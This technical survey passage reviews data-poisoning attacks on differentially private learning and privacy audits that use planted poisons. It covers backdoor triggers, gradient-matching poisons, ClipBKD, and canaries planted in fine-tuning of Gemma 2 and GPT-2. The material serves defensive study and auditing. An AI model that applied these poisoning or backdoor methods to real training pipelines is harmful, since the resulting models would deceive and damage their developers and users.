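The main test used 317 random points in two dimensions, labelled by which side of a diagonal line they fell on. The victim was logistic regression with objective perturbation at ε = 0.1. The attacker's evaluation set had 317 points labelled by a vertical line instead. Ma and colleagues tried three attack goals, and for each one a lower value of the attacker's objective means a more successful attack.

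| Attacker's goal | Average cost, 10 poisons | Average cost, all 317 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on the evaluation set | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Lower the loss on the evaluation set | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Bring the weights close to a target | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Ten poisons, about 3% of the data, did not reduce the cost significantly. Costs fell steadily as the number of poisons rose from 20 to 100, but 100 poisons are almost a third of this dataset.

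The attack on the weights shows why it helps to include the noise in the search. The target weights were (2.6, 0), which ordinary logistic regression learns from the evaluation set. An attacker who ignored the noise could replace the training data with that set, but under the private learner the attacker's objective, which the attack minimises, would then average 2.12. The attack found data that would give (2.21, 0.04) without noise, slightly off target, but that lowered the average to 1.08. (Ma and colleagues also report 1.20, the figure in the table, for what appears to be the same attack.) Without noise, the objective for this data would be 0.08, so nearly all of the 1.08 comes from the noise. The attack probably gained by making the loss steeper around its minimum, so that the same noise shifts the weights less.

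Ma and colleagues then tested the attack on real data. One dataset describes the spines of 310 orthopaedic patients by six measurements, and the model predicts whether a spine is abnormal. The attacker wanted the model to classify a cluster of ten similar abnormal patients as normal. At ε = 0.1, under both objective and output perturbation, the attack brought the average loss on these patients, measured against the false label, below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both classes equal probability. Ma and colleagues count this as success, but an average loss just below 0.69 means only that the models lean towards the false label on average. It doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, and many individual training runs could still classify the patients correctly.

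The other dataset has 1,598 red wines with eleven measurements each, and the attack targeted ridge regression trained at ε = 1, a much weaker privacy guarantee. In this test the attacker could change labels as well as features, and tried to make the model give the highest rating to a wine of the lowest quality. Altering 100 wines, 6.3% of the data, substantially lowered the attacker's cost function under both kinds of perturbation.

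### The gap to the proved minimum

The gap between these results and the theorem could come from weak attacks or a loose bound. For large k, the bound is certainly loose. An attacker with 317 poisons controls the whole dataset, and at ε = 0.1 the theorem would let that attacker divide a non-negative cost by nearly 60 trillion, but the attacks stopped at 0.32 and 1.20. The fixed labels do not limit the attacker, because the model has no intercept and moving a point to its mirror image has the same effect as flipping its label. But inputs have length at most 1, which limits how steep the loss can be, so the noise always scatters the weights to some extent. The theorem uses only ε, so it does not account for this.

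The explanation is less clear for small k. With 10 poisons, the theorem allows a cost to fall to 37% of its clean value, but the attacks reduced it by much less. A better attack might close part of that gap.

Ma and colleagues also fixed k at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5. The attack worked better as privacy weakened, and they describe its cost as approaching the bound. For a non-negative cost, that bound is only 0.005% of the clean cost even at ε = 0.1, so approaching it means only that the cost was falling towards zero.

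Later work on ordinary logistic regression gives some idea of how much a better search could gain. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, let the attacker add poisoned examples equal to 5% to 20% of the training set to maximise the loss on clean data. They ran a quick local search, then hour-long global searches that also compute an upper limit on what any attack could achieve. None of the 128 global searches proved that an attack was the best possible. With the stronger of their two formulations, the limit was between 4% and 78% above the best attack found.

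The quick search may often be nearly as good as the long one. On a spam dataset with 5% poisons, it reached an average loss of about 908 over five splits of the data, while an hour of global search on one split reached 913. Those poisons cut test accuracy by 26 percentage points, but the same share cut it by only 1.4 points on a breast cancer dataset. Costa and colleagues studied learners without added noise, so their limits don't transfer directly to private learners. Still, if simple searches on small convex models come within a factor of two of the best attack, weak attacks can't explain much of a gap of many trillionfold.

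The worst possible attack is even harder to compute exactly for models trained step by step. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the poisons, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack, but so far only for small linear models, and only for fixed starting weights and a fixed data order. DP-SGD draws new batches and noise in every run, so the worst attack on one fixed run may not be the worst on average.

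### Moving to neural networks

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) explains that the shortcut of differentiating the optimality condition is reliable only when the loss is strongly convex. For neural networks, its attack instead differentiates through every step of training to find how each pixel of each poisoned image affects the finished model. The attacker alters 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) before training starts. In each round of the search, the attacker trains a new network with new random starting weights and a new data order, much as Ma and colleagues draw new noise, so the poisons don't depend on any one run.

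This indiscriminate attack lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The best earlier method, Gradient Canceling, lowered it by less than one percentage point when its poisons had to be valid images. Gradient Canceling first chooses a bad model and then searches for poisons that make training converge to that model.

The 2025 attack depends on knowing the training procedure. Differentiating through training required a few changes to make the network smoother. Adding the same poisons to a standard network's training set lowered its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 14 for the modified network. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which introduced Gradient Canceling, states that most poisoning attacks, including its own, assume a lot of knowledge about the victim and may not be realistic. Both attacks targeted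 ordinary training, not DP-SGD.

### Poisons built to produce a chosen gradient

An attacker can also decide what gradient would harm the model and then construct an example that produces it. *Witches' Brew* (2020) used gradient matching for targeted attacks with poisons fixed before training, and it worked even on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large image dataset. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) used this approach for an indiscriminate attack that can make a network useless.

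The attacker here is much stronger than usual. At every training step, the attacker sees the current weights and adds newly made poisons to the batch. The attacker can't see the clean examples in the batch, but estimates their gradients using other data from the same distribution. The attacker then chooses a harmful gradient and adjusts the pixels and labels of the poisons until their average gradient is as close to it as possible, keeping every pixel within the valid range. An exact match may not exist, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust and the network has 1.6 million weights.

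The most effective harmful gradient came from Little is Enough, an attack designed for distributed training. It takes the average clean gradient and shifts each coordinate by a multiple of that coordinate's standard deviation among the clean gradients. With plain SGD and 1% poisons in each batch, three of four training runs diverged, although every poison was a valid image. At the same 1% rate, poisons designed to reverse the training step or turn it 90 degrees slowed training only slightly.

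Attacking a model with poisoned images is harder than attacking it with gradients. When Bouaziz and colleagues let the attacker submit gradients directly, controlling 1% of them was enough for all three attacks to reduce accuracy to about 10%, chance level for ten classes. This held for both SGD and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the averaged gradient. With poisoned images, the same small network trained with Adam never collapsed. Even with 20% of the images poisoned, its best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%, though it took 17 to 34 epochs to reach that peak instead of 4.

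Bouaziz and colleagues tested a robust aggregation rule, Multi-Krum, but not per-example gradient clipping or differentially private noise. The "clipping" in their method only keeps pixel values in range. Multi-Krum discards gradients that lie far from their nearest neighbours and averages the rest. When it was set to tolerate 10% bad gradients and poisons made up 5% of each batch, it kept 91% of the Little is Enough poisons, and accuracy fell sharply. It kept only about 0.02% of the poisons built to reverse the training step. Overall, Multi-Krum still made training more robust, though it slightly reduced accuracy.

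The 1% figure is also the poisoned share of each batch, not the number of poisons k. Over 50 epochs, an attacker who makes new poisons at every step would make about half as many different poisons as there are clean images. Having a poison in every batch is itself a large advantage. In the earlier example with σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, a poison that enters one batch in a hundred has a μ of about 0.25, but one that enters every batch has a μ of 25, at which the privacy guarantee is worthless. This attacker could also see the effect of all the noise added so far, because it is already in the current weights. Bouaziz and colleagues call the threat model impractical for now.

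Per-example clipping would probably prevent the sudden divergence. With clipping, one poisoned example among 99 clean ones could reverse a step only if the clean gradients nearly cancelled, leaving a sum with norm less than C.

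## Privacy audits that use poisons as probes

The attacks above are meant to damage a model or make it commit a chosen mistake. Privacy auditors have an easier task, because they only need to detect whether the training data contained poisons. If an auditor can tell poisoned training runs from clean ones more reliably than some value of ε permits, the true ε must be larger than that value. An audit therefore gives a lower bound on ε, while a privacy proof gives an upper bound. Jagielski and colleagues were the first to audit DP-SGD with poisons. Ma and colleagues had used ε to bound the effect of poisons, and the audit uses the same inequality to bound ε from the poisons' observed effect.

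### From error rates to a bound on ε

The auditor proceeds in five steps.

1. Copy the clean dataset and replace k random examples in the copy with poisons.
2. Train 500 models on each dataset, with fresh randomness every time. Give each model a score, such as its loss on the poison, and choose the threshold that best separates the two groups.
3. Train another 500 models on each dataset and count how many in each group pass the threshold.
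4. Turn the counts into cautious estimates. Take a lower confidence limit p₁ for the share of poisoned models that pass and an upper confidence limit p₀ for the share of clean ones.
5. Report ln(p₁/p₀)/k as the measured ε.

Step 3 uses new models because a threshold chosen on the first thousand can fit them by luck. The audit divides by k because, under group privacy, k poisons can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε).

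Suppose all 500 poisoned models pass the threshold and no clean model does. The ratio of their observed pass rates is infinite, but 500 trials can't rule out rare exceptions. Jagielski and colleagues therefore use exact Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals. At 99% confidence, the pass rate is at least 98.9% for poisoned models and at most 1.1% for clean ones. With one poison, this gives a measured ε of 4.54, the highest value a 500-trial audit can produce, even if the training procedure provides no privacy at all. With eight poisons, the maximum falls to 4.54/8, or 0.57. Extra poisons make the two groups easier to tell apart but also lower this maximum, so they help mainly when the noise is strong.

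The auditor can also count the models that fail the threshold. If 80% of poisoned models and 40% of clean ones pass, the ratio of the passing shares is 2, and the ratio of the failing shares, 60% to 20%, is 3. Differential privacy limits both ratios, so the auditor may use the larger and report ln 3 = 1.10 instead of ln 2 = 0.69. The formula in step 5 assumes δ is zero. For a positive δ, the auditor solves the full group-privacy inequality for ε, but this made little difference here because the estimated shares were never very close to zero.

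### Poisons that still work under clipping

Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary backdoor, adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the corner of some images and giving those images a false label. When they trained on a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST with clipping but no noise, they measured an ε of at most 0.11, although the proved ε in that setting is infinite.

Logistic regression shows why the backdoor did so badly. The gradient of a poison with input xₚ and label yₚ is

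ℓ′(w·xₚ + b, yₚ) · xₚ,

where w and b are the model's weights and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. The slope lies between −1 and 1 and is steepest when the model is badly wrong. Ordinary backdoors rely on steep slopes, since a poison with twice the slope does the work of two. Under clipping, extra slope gains nothing once the gradient is longer than C.

Their clipping-aware attack, ClipBKD, uses poisons whose gradients point in a direction where clean examples have small gradients, rather than trying to make the poisons' gradients larger. Suppose the clean inputs are (±1, ±0.1) with random signs. The gradients of 100 clean examples then add up to a random total with a standard deviation of up to 10 along the first axis, but at most 1 along the second. A poison whose clipped gradient has length 1 is therefore hard to notice if the gradient points along the first axis, and fairly easy to notice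 if it points along the second.

Finding such a direction in general depends on how strongly a clean example x pushes along the poison's gradient. This is the product of the two slopes and xₚ·x, and the more it varies, the harder the poison is to detect. The slopes depend on the current weights, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. But no slope exceeds 1, so the mean square of the product is at most the mean square of xₚ·x, which the attacker can compute from the data alone. Jagielski and colleagues state this bound for variances, but that version can fail. If xₚ·x is the same for every clean example, its variance is zero, yet the gradients still vary with the slopes. The bound does hold for mean squares, which their algorithm minimises.

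ClipBKD uses singular value decomposition to split a dataset into perpendicular directions, ranked by how far the data extend along each. It takes the last direction, along which the data extend least, and scales it to the length of a typical training example. It then gives this input the label to which an already trained model assigns the lowest probability, which makes the gradient as long as possible. It replaces k random training examples with k copies of this poison. To test a finished model, the auditor compares the model's outputs on the poison and on an input of all zeros.

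On CIFAR-10 the trainers updated only the last layer of a pretrained network, so the attacker couldn't choose that layer's inputs directly. Instead, the attacker optimised an image's pixels for 10,000 steps so that the frozen layers would map it to a low-variance direction. The ordinary backdoor never gave a positive ε on this dataset.

ClipBKD depends on there being a direction in which the data have little spread. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that data spread equally in all directions may be less vulnerable. For ridge regression with output perturbation, they prove that the attack measures a fraction of the proved ε, and that this fraction falls as the spread in the data's narrowest direction grows.

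### Clipping norm, noise and starting weights

The main experiments used logistic regression and small networks with 32 hidden units. For each setting, Jagielski and colleagues tried k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 and reported the highest result, so the chance of an overstatement is slightly higher than the nominal 1%. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, they measured an ε of 0.46 for a network with a proved ε of 4. Ordinary membership inference, which uses the loss to guess whether a normal example was in the training data, gave only 0.04. An attacker could guess correctly whether a particular example was in the training data up to 98% of the time at an ε of 4, and up to 61% of the time at an ε of 0.46.

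They then varied the clipping norm, the noise and the starting weights. The table gives the measured ε for the small network on Fashion-MNIST. "Fixed" means every model started from the same weights, and "random" means each model drew new ones from the usual distribution.

| Proved ε | σ | Fixed, C = 0.5 | Fixed, C = 1 | Fixed, C = 2 | Random, C = 0.5 | Random, C = 1 | Random, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
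| 1 | 5.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 2.15 | 2.16 | 2.43 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Infinite | 0 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

With fixed starting weights, the measured ε depends on the noise and hardly at all on C, since a larger C strengthens the poison and the noise equally. With random starting weights, C has the larger effect. Removing the noise at C = 0.5 raised the measured ε only from 0.06 to 0.10, while increasing C from 0.5 to 2 at a proved ε of 4 raised it from 0.08 to 0.54. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the clipping norm mattered more than the amount of noise, although the standard privacy proofs do not depend on C. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% in every setting, so accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences.

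The training settings suggest an explanation. With a learning rate of 0.15, a batch size of 250, 24 epochs and C = 1, one poison could move the weights by at most 24 × 0.15/250 = 0.0144 in total. Each first-layer weight starts at a random value with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Clean examples barely change the weights in ClipBKD's direction, so training doesn't erase the random starting value there, and this value masks the poison's effect much as added noise would. A larger C lets the poison move the weights further without changing the spread of their starting values.

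The finding applies only to short training runs that start from weights the attacker doesn't know. On Purchase-100, the learning rate was 2, training lasted 100 epochs, and a penalty on large weights helped erase the starting values. One poison could move the weights by up to 0.8 at a clipping norm C of 1. With the usual random start and a proved ε of 4, the measured ε was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30 for the three clipping norms, so C made almost no difference. Random starting weights also give no protection when a trainer fine-tunes a public model, since the attacker can download the same weights.

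Even with fixed starting weights, the measured ε on Fashion-MNIST was four to eight times smaller than the proved one. Weak poisons may explain little of this gap. By the Gaussian approximation, one poison in the run with a proved ε of 1 has a μ of about 0.2. Eight perfect poisons, hidden only by the noise, would have a μ of 1.6, and 500 trials at 99% confidence would then give a measured ε of about 0.24. The same rough estimate for a proved ε of 4 is 0.85. ClipBKD reached 0.15 and 0.89 in these two settings. Much of the gap therefore came from the statistical limits of the audit.

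### Giving the attacker more access

Later auditors narrowed the gap with better statistics and stronger attackers. *Adversary Instantiation* compares six attackers with different kinds of access. Most of its experiments use 1,000 trials, which limits the ε they can measure to 5.60. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, reduced the number of training runs to two for an attacker who sees every step. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced it to one.

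| Audit | What the attacker planted | What the attacker saw | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversary Instantiation* | An ordinary CIFAR-10 image | Finished model's outputs | 4 | 0.31 |
| *Adversary Instantiation* | A crafted shopping record | Model after every step | 2 | 0.25 |
| *Adversary Instantiation* | A new crafted record at every step | Model after every step | 2 | 0.37 |
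| *Adversary Instantiation* | A gradient, and all the other data | Every step | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues | A blank or mislabelled CIFAR-10 image | Finished model's outputs | 8 | about 1.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues | A gradient among ordinary CIFAR-10 data | Every step | 8 | 5.8 to 7.1 |
| Steinke and colleagues | Many examples in CIFAR-10 | Every step | 4 | 1.8 |

The attacker in *Adversary Instantiation* crafts a record by training private models with the victim's settings, then adjusting an input until these models have a high loss on it. A model that has trained on this input will have a noticeably lower loss on it. Seeing the model after every training step gave this attacker only a slight advantage over seeing the finished model, but the advantage grew when the attacker could also craft a new poison at each step.

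The measured ε came close to the proved one only when the attacker could plant a gradient directly and also choose the other training data. The attacker labels the other data as the untrained model does, so their gradients are essentially zero. The learning rate is also zero, so the model never changes and only the noise hides the planted gradient. In this extreme case, described earlier, the measured ε was 3.6 and the proved ε was 4, so no better proof can lower ε much without further assumptions about the attacker or the training.

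Nasr and colleagues obtained almost as close a result on ordinary data by changing the statistics. The usual audit takes the ratio of two probabilities, which comes close to e^ε only for very rare outcomes. For example, if a procedure has μ = 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of about 1, an attacker who raises false alarms on 23% of clean runs can detect at most 31% of poisoned ones. Even with the best possible attack and infinitely many trials at that threshold, the usual audit would report only ln(0.31/0.23) ≈ 0.3.

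Nasr and colleagues use the known bell shape of the noise instead. They compute

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-negative rate),

with upper confidence limits for both error rates, and convert μ to ε at the end. In a test on the extreme case with no other data, 1,000 observations were enough for a close estimate, while the usual method needed 100 million. Two training runs supply thousands of observations, because each step counts as one. The planted gradient is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals C, and the auditor checks how far each noisy gradient sum extends in that coordinate. For random batches, they replace the formula with a numerical calculation.

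An attacker who plants images but sees every training step can also get a measured ε close to the proved one. Nasr and colleagues did so on a Wide ResNet, a deep image network, for proved ε below 10, by crafting a new image for the model's current weights. On a simpler convolutional network, the gap between measured and proved ε was large. The first 250 of 2,500 steps gave a higher measured ε than the whole run, so the images became less effective as training went on.

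The attacker who sees only the finished model most resembles an ordinary poisoner. To test this setting, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with the planted image and 1,000 without it. Their result of 1.6 was for the Wide ResNet, and the results on other networks and datasets were much lower. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that two teams have since obtained nearly tight results with access only to the finished model, one of them with a single fixed image. Hiding the intermediate models therefore doesn't reliably keep the true ε far below the proved one.

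### Clipping without noise

Nasr and colleagues also tested per-example clipping without noise on the Wide ResNet. The measured ε was 23.4 at C = 0.1, 26.8 at C = 1 and 41.0 at C = 10. The highest value measurable with their 2,000 models was 44.0. These figures come from a formula that assumes Gaussian noise, and there was none, so they are best read as measures of how distinguishable the two groups of models were. An ε of 23.4 corresponds to telling the groups apart about 97% of the time. A smaller C made detection slightly harder but didn't prevent it.

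This seems to contradict the 0.10 to 0.79 that Jagielski and colleagues measured when training without noise and from random starting weights. The results probably differ because their small network could move only a short distance from its starting weights, while a deep network with enough training can memorise a single mislabelled image wherever it starts. The low figures on the small network are therefore weak evidence that clipping alone would hide a poison in a larger one.

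Audits can also expose code that clips a batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Nasr and colleagues audited one such implementation, whose claimed ε was 1.27, and measured an ε above 35 for a single step. The measured value was so high because the noise was scaled to one example's share of the average, which is far too little noise when the average itself is clipped.

### Audits from a single training run

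Training thousands of models is impractical for large networks, so Steinke and colleagues put many independent tests into one training run. They choose a set of examples and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, they score each of these examples, guess that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and make no guess about the rest.

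If δ is zero, ε-privacy limits the chance that a guess is correct to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching any given number of correct guesses is no higher than if the guesses were independent and each were correct with that probability. If 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least about 2. A positive δ adds a small correction.

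This audit plants many examples in the training data but doesn't divide its result by their number, because the coin flips are independent and each guess tests the effect of one example. The result therefore applies to k = 1, whereas ClipBKD tests the joint effect of k identical poisons.

Auditing with a single run is somewhat less precise. Steinke and colleagues measured an ε of 1.8 with access to every training step, where the proved bound was 4. Their planted examples lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves the estimate by adding up the observations for each planted example over the whole run and treating the normalised total as Gaussian. This uses the many small steps in DP-SGD, much as Nasr and colleagues did with two runs.

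### Audits of language models

Choosing what to plant is harder for language models, because text consists of discrete tokens that an attacker can't adjust smoothly like pixels. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) found a simple alternative while fine-tuning Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on a collection of chat dialogues. Gemma's vocabulary contains many tokens that never occur in those dialogues, and the auditors planted examples made of them. The results were similar to those for image classifiers. The method probably works for the same reason as ClipBKD, since clean text barely changes weights that matter mainly for a token it never contains.

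*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports audits of GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Enron emails with proved ε of 4 and 8. The auditors planted text and tested the model after fine-tuning. When training updated all the weights, the measured ε was mostly above 1. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it was not always above 1. These results are closer to the 1.6 that Nasr and colleagues got from a finished image model than to the nearly tight results of attackers who plant gradients.

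Weak probes could explain much of the remaining gap. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes DP-SGD fine-tuning with C = 1 and a noise multiplier of only 1/256. If each planted text takes part in five steps, the proved guarantee is a μ of about 572, which is almost no privacy. Yet most types of planted text remained hard to detect. The auditors could identify more than 75% of the planted examples, with false alarms on 25% of the others, only when the planted texts were sampled from another language model. Those rates correspond to a μ of about 1.35. With so little noise, the other types of planted text must have been poor probes or had little effect on the model, so a low ε measured with them would not show how well the noise works.

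### Detecting a poison and profiting from it

An auditor succeeds if poisoning shifts some measurable quantity by more than it usually varies between runs, while an attacker has to change what the model does. Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" when a score is above zero. Over many clean runs, the score on the attacker's image averages −5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and poisoning raises the average to −4. The auditor can tell the poisoned models from the clean ones almost perfectly, but none of them predicts "cat" for that image.

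ClipBKD has a similarly narrow aim. The auditor tests the model on the exact input that the attacker planted, which need not look like a real image or shopping record. In a real backdoor attack, one trigger must work on many natural inputs, including some the attacker has never seen. The attacker in *Adversary Instantiation* who crafts a new poison at every step comes somewhat closer to a targeted attack, because the test input is not in the training data, but this attacker still aims only for a detectable change in the loss on that input.

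An attack that succeeds with a small number of poisons, k, is always a successful audit too, but not every successful audit is a successful attack. For example, if ten poisons raise the probability of a mistake from 1% to 50%, an auditor who counts that mistake over enough runs will measure an ε of at least ln(50)/10, or about 0.39.

A measured ε does not give a reliable minimum for the number of poisons an attacker needs, because it is only a lower bound on the true ε. On Purchase-100, the proved ε of 4 allows one poison to raise the probability of a mistake from 1% to 50%. Putting the measured ε of 0.46 into the same formula gives a minimum of nine poisons, but a better probe might show that the true ε is higher, in which case fewer could be enough.

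Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that ranks training examples by how unusual they look to the current private model and removes the most unusual ones. An example's score depends on the other examples only through that model, so the filter leaves the proved ε unchanged. In existing audits that use planted examples and access only to the finished model, the filter lowered the measured ε to about zero, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The measured ε also fell, though not always to zero, for planted examples that they designed to get past the filter. They point out that either the filtered procedure is more private than has been proved or the current probes are too weak to show otherwise. The filter is promising against a few conspicuous poisons, but the audits don't test larger numbers of ordinary-looking poisons that work together.

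## Experiments that vary clipping and noise on image and tabular models

Developers who want a defence need to know how often attacks still succeed when training clips gradients and adds noise, and which of the two makes attacks fail. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first broad sets of experiments on this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They used DP-SGD purely as a defence, varying the clipping norm C and the noise multiplier σ separately, and never calculated ε.

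### How poison gradients differ from clean ones

Hong and colleagues first compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean images on Fashion-MNIST, using two kinds of poison. For the first, they blended a picture of a coat into a picture of a dress and kept the label "dress", which contradicts the labels on clean images of coats. For the second, they put a white square in the corner of 1% of the images and labelled them "coat", as in an ordinary backdoor.

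The poisons' average gradient was longer in both cases. The difference was larger when a model that had already learned the clean data continued training with poisons, because its clean gradients had shrunk by then. The blended images pushed the model against the clean gradient. The backdoor images also had long gradients at first, but these shrank as the model learned the white square.

Hong and colleagues concluded that a general defence should limit the length of gradients and reduce differences in their direction, an approach they call gradient shaping. DP-SGD was an existing method they could try, but it only partly meets these aims. Clipping limits a gradient's length but leaves its direction unchanged, and the noise is random, so neither turns a poisoned example's gradient towards the clean ones.

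These measurements may exaggerate how much more per-example clipping shrinks poison gradients than clean ones, because they compare average gradients and clipping acts on individual ones. Gradients of clean images from different classes partly cancel, so their average can be short even if each one is long, while gradients of poisons made with the same recipe point in similar directions, so their average stays long.

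*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies training that estimates gradients from changes in the loss when the weights move slightly. Its experiments use clipping without privacy noise, on training data that include deliberately wrong labels. Training clipped the mislabelled examples significantly more often than the others, and clipping improved test accuracy until about half the data had wrong labels. The wrong labels were not chosen to do damage, so the result applies more to careless labelling than to attacks.

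### Attacks on overall accuracy

To test indiscriminate attacks, Hong and colleagues used a differentially private version of the Adam optimiser to train a logistic regression model to tell dresses from coats. They added up to 4,320 poisons to 10,800 clean images. They call the maximum 40% poisons, but it is 29% of the final training set. They measured the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the clean model's accuracy.

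When the attacker flipped labels at random, the drop was 0.028 without clipping and 0.011 with C = 4. Clipping more than halved the damage, but the damage was small even without clipping. At a test accuracy of about 80%, the improvement amounts to roughly 27 of the 2,000 test images.

Clipping failed against a stronger attack that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017. With C between 4 and 8 it made no difference, and with C = 2 the drop grew from 0.178 to 0.217. Hong and colleagues found that the 4,320 poisons were 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. The model learned these first, getting over 90% of the poisons right but fewer than 80% of the clean training images. Under random flipping it learned the clean images first, getting over 80% of them right but under 30% of the poisons.

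A batch of 300 contains about 79 copies of that coat on average, all with the same gradient. Clipping limits each copy's gradient to length C, but the clipped gradients still add up. It also shortens the gradients of clean images that the poisoned model gets wrong, which would otherwise help to correct it. This may be why clipping made things worse. The average poison gradient went from 2.5 to 3.6 times the length of the average clean one. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and a check for duplicate images would remove nearly all of the poison.

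Adding noise gave no further protection against either attack. But Hong and colleagues tried only very weak noise, with σ from 0.0000001 to 0.1, because they ruled out levels that reduced accuracy too much, so their results don't show what stronger noise would do. Even at σ = 0.1, if σ is defined as in their software library, the noise is only about three or four times as long as one clipped gradient, and each batch contains 300 of them.

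*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) tested clipped and noisy gradients in deep networks against an indiscriminate attack that makes small changes to the pixels of training images. Clipping and noise didn't restore the lost accuracy. Training on deliberately perturbed images worked better, but accuracy was still lower than that of a model trained on clean data.

### Targeted attacks with one poison and with many

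The targeted experiments used Poison Frogs, an attack by Shafahi and colleagues (2018). The attacker slightly alters an example from one class until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target. The label stays correct, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. The victim then retrains an existing model on data that includes the altered example.

Hong and colleagues attacked 100 targets, with up to 100 candidate poisons for each. They counted an attack as successful if any candidate made the model misclassify the target at any point in 50 epochs of retraining. These rules favor the attacker, who would succeed less often with a single try.

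| Dataset and model | No defence | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 46.6% | 9.3% (C = 0.1) | 9.0% (C = 4, σ = 0.01) |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | not stated | 1.3% (C = 1) | 0% (C = 2, σ = 0.8) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 50.0% | 21.0% (C = 0.1) | 21.2% (σ = 0.4) |

Hong and colleagues conclude that noise lowers the success rate further, but these figures are weak evidence for that. The two results on Purchase-100 match 7 successes in 75 targets and 7 in 78. On Fashion-MNIST the difference is probably a single target. The noisy runs also used a larger C on the first two datasets, so they don't isolate the effect of noise.

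On CIFAR-10, clipping alone reduced the model's accuracy by 48%, while clipping with noise reduced it by 15%. Noise shouldn't improve accuracy by that much, so the clipping threshold C was probably larger in the noisy runs too.

A small C also slows learning, which could explain part of its success as a defense. Over 50 epochs of plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 100, one poison can move the weights by at most 0.32 when C = 8, but only 0.004 when C = 0.1. Retraining starts from a model that already classifies the target correctly, and a model whose weights barely change will keep doing so. An unclipped run with a lower learning rate would have tested this explanation, but Hong and colleagues don't report one.

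Clipping did not stop an attacker who could use several poisons. On Purchase-100, the attack on logistic regression succeeded for at least 94.7% of targets at every clipping norm from 8 to 0.1. Tighter clipping raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43 and lowered the model's accuracy by about 1%. Lowering the clipping norm below 0.1 gave no further protection.

Strong noise stopped or nearly stopped the attack, but it also made the models much less accurate. With C = 4 and σ = 0.4, the success rate against logistic regression fell to 7.1% and the attacker needed 27.5 poisons on average, while the model lost 75% of its accuracy. For a small neural network with σ = 1, the success rate was zero and the model lost 61% of its accuracy.

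Hong and colleagues explain the difference between one poison and many by noting that several poisons can enter the same batch, where their clipped gradients add up. Random noise takes more poisons to overcome, but the noise stays the same size throughout training while clean gradients shrink. Late in training, it therefore overwhelms what the model is still learning from clean data. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

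Hong and colleagues also trained logistic regression privately on clean data, then retrained it in the ordinary way on poisoned data. A single poison succeeded for 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% when the first stage was also ordinary. With several poisons the attack always worked, but it needed 3.47 on average instead of 1.79. Limits on the poisons' gradients can't explain these differences, because only the training on clean data was private. In a toy experiment with two-dimensional data, the privately trained model was more confident near its decision boundary, and Hong and colleagues think poisons must therefore change it more to flip a prediction. If they are right, some of DP-SGD's protection comes from the kind of model it produces.

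### Choosing the baseline

A year later, in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) attributed much of private training's success against poisoning to techniques it borrows from robust machine learning, such as clipping. They argued that differential privacy itself isn't the defence.

Their argument depends on what one compares the private model with. Ma and colleagues had compared private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data. Oprea and Jagielski use ordinary training as the baseline, because a developer deciding whether to adopt privacy as a defence needs to know how it compares with doing nothing. If L is the loss on the target's true label, their measure of vulnerability is

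V = [L(private, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean)] / [L(ordinary, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean)].

A perfect defence scores 0, and a defence that is no better than ordinary training scores 1.

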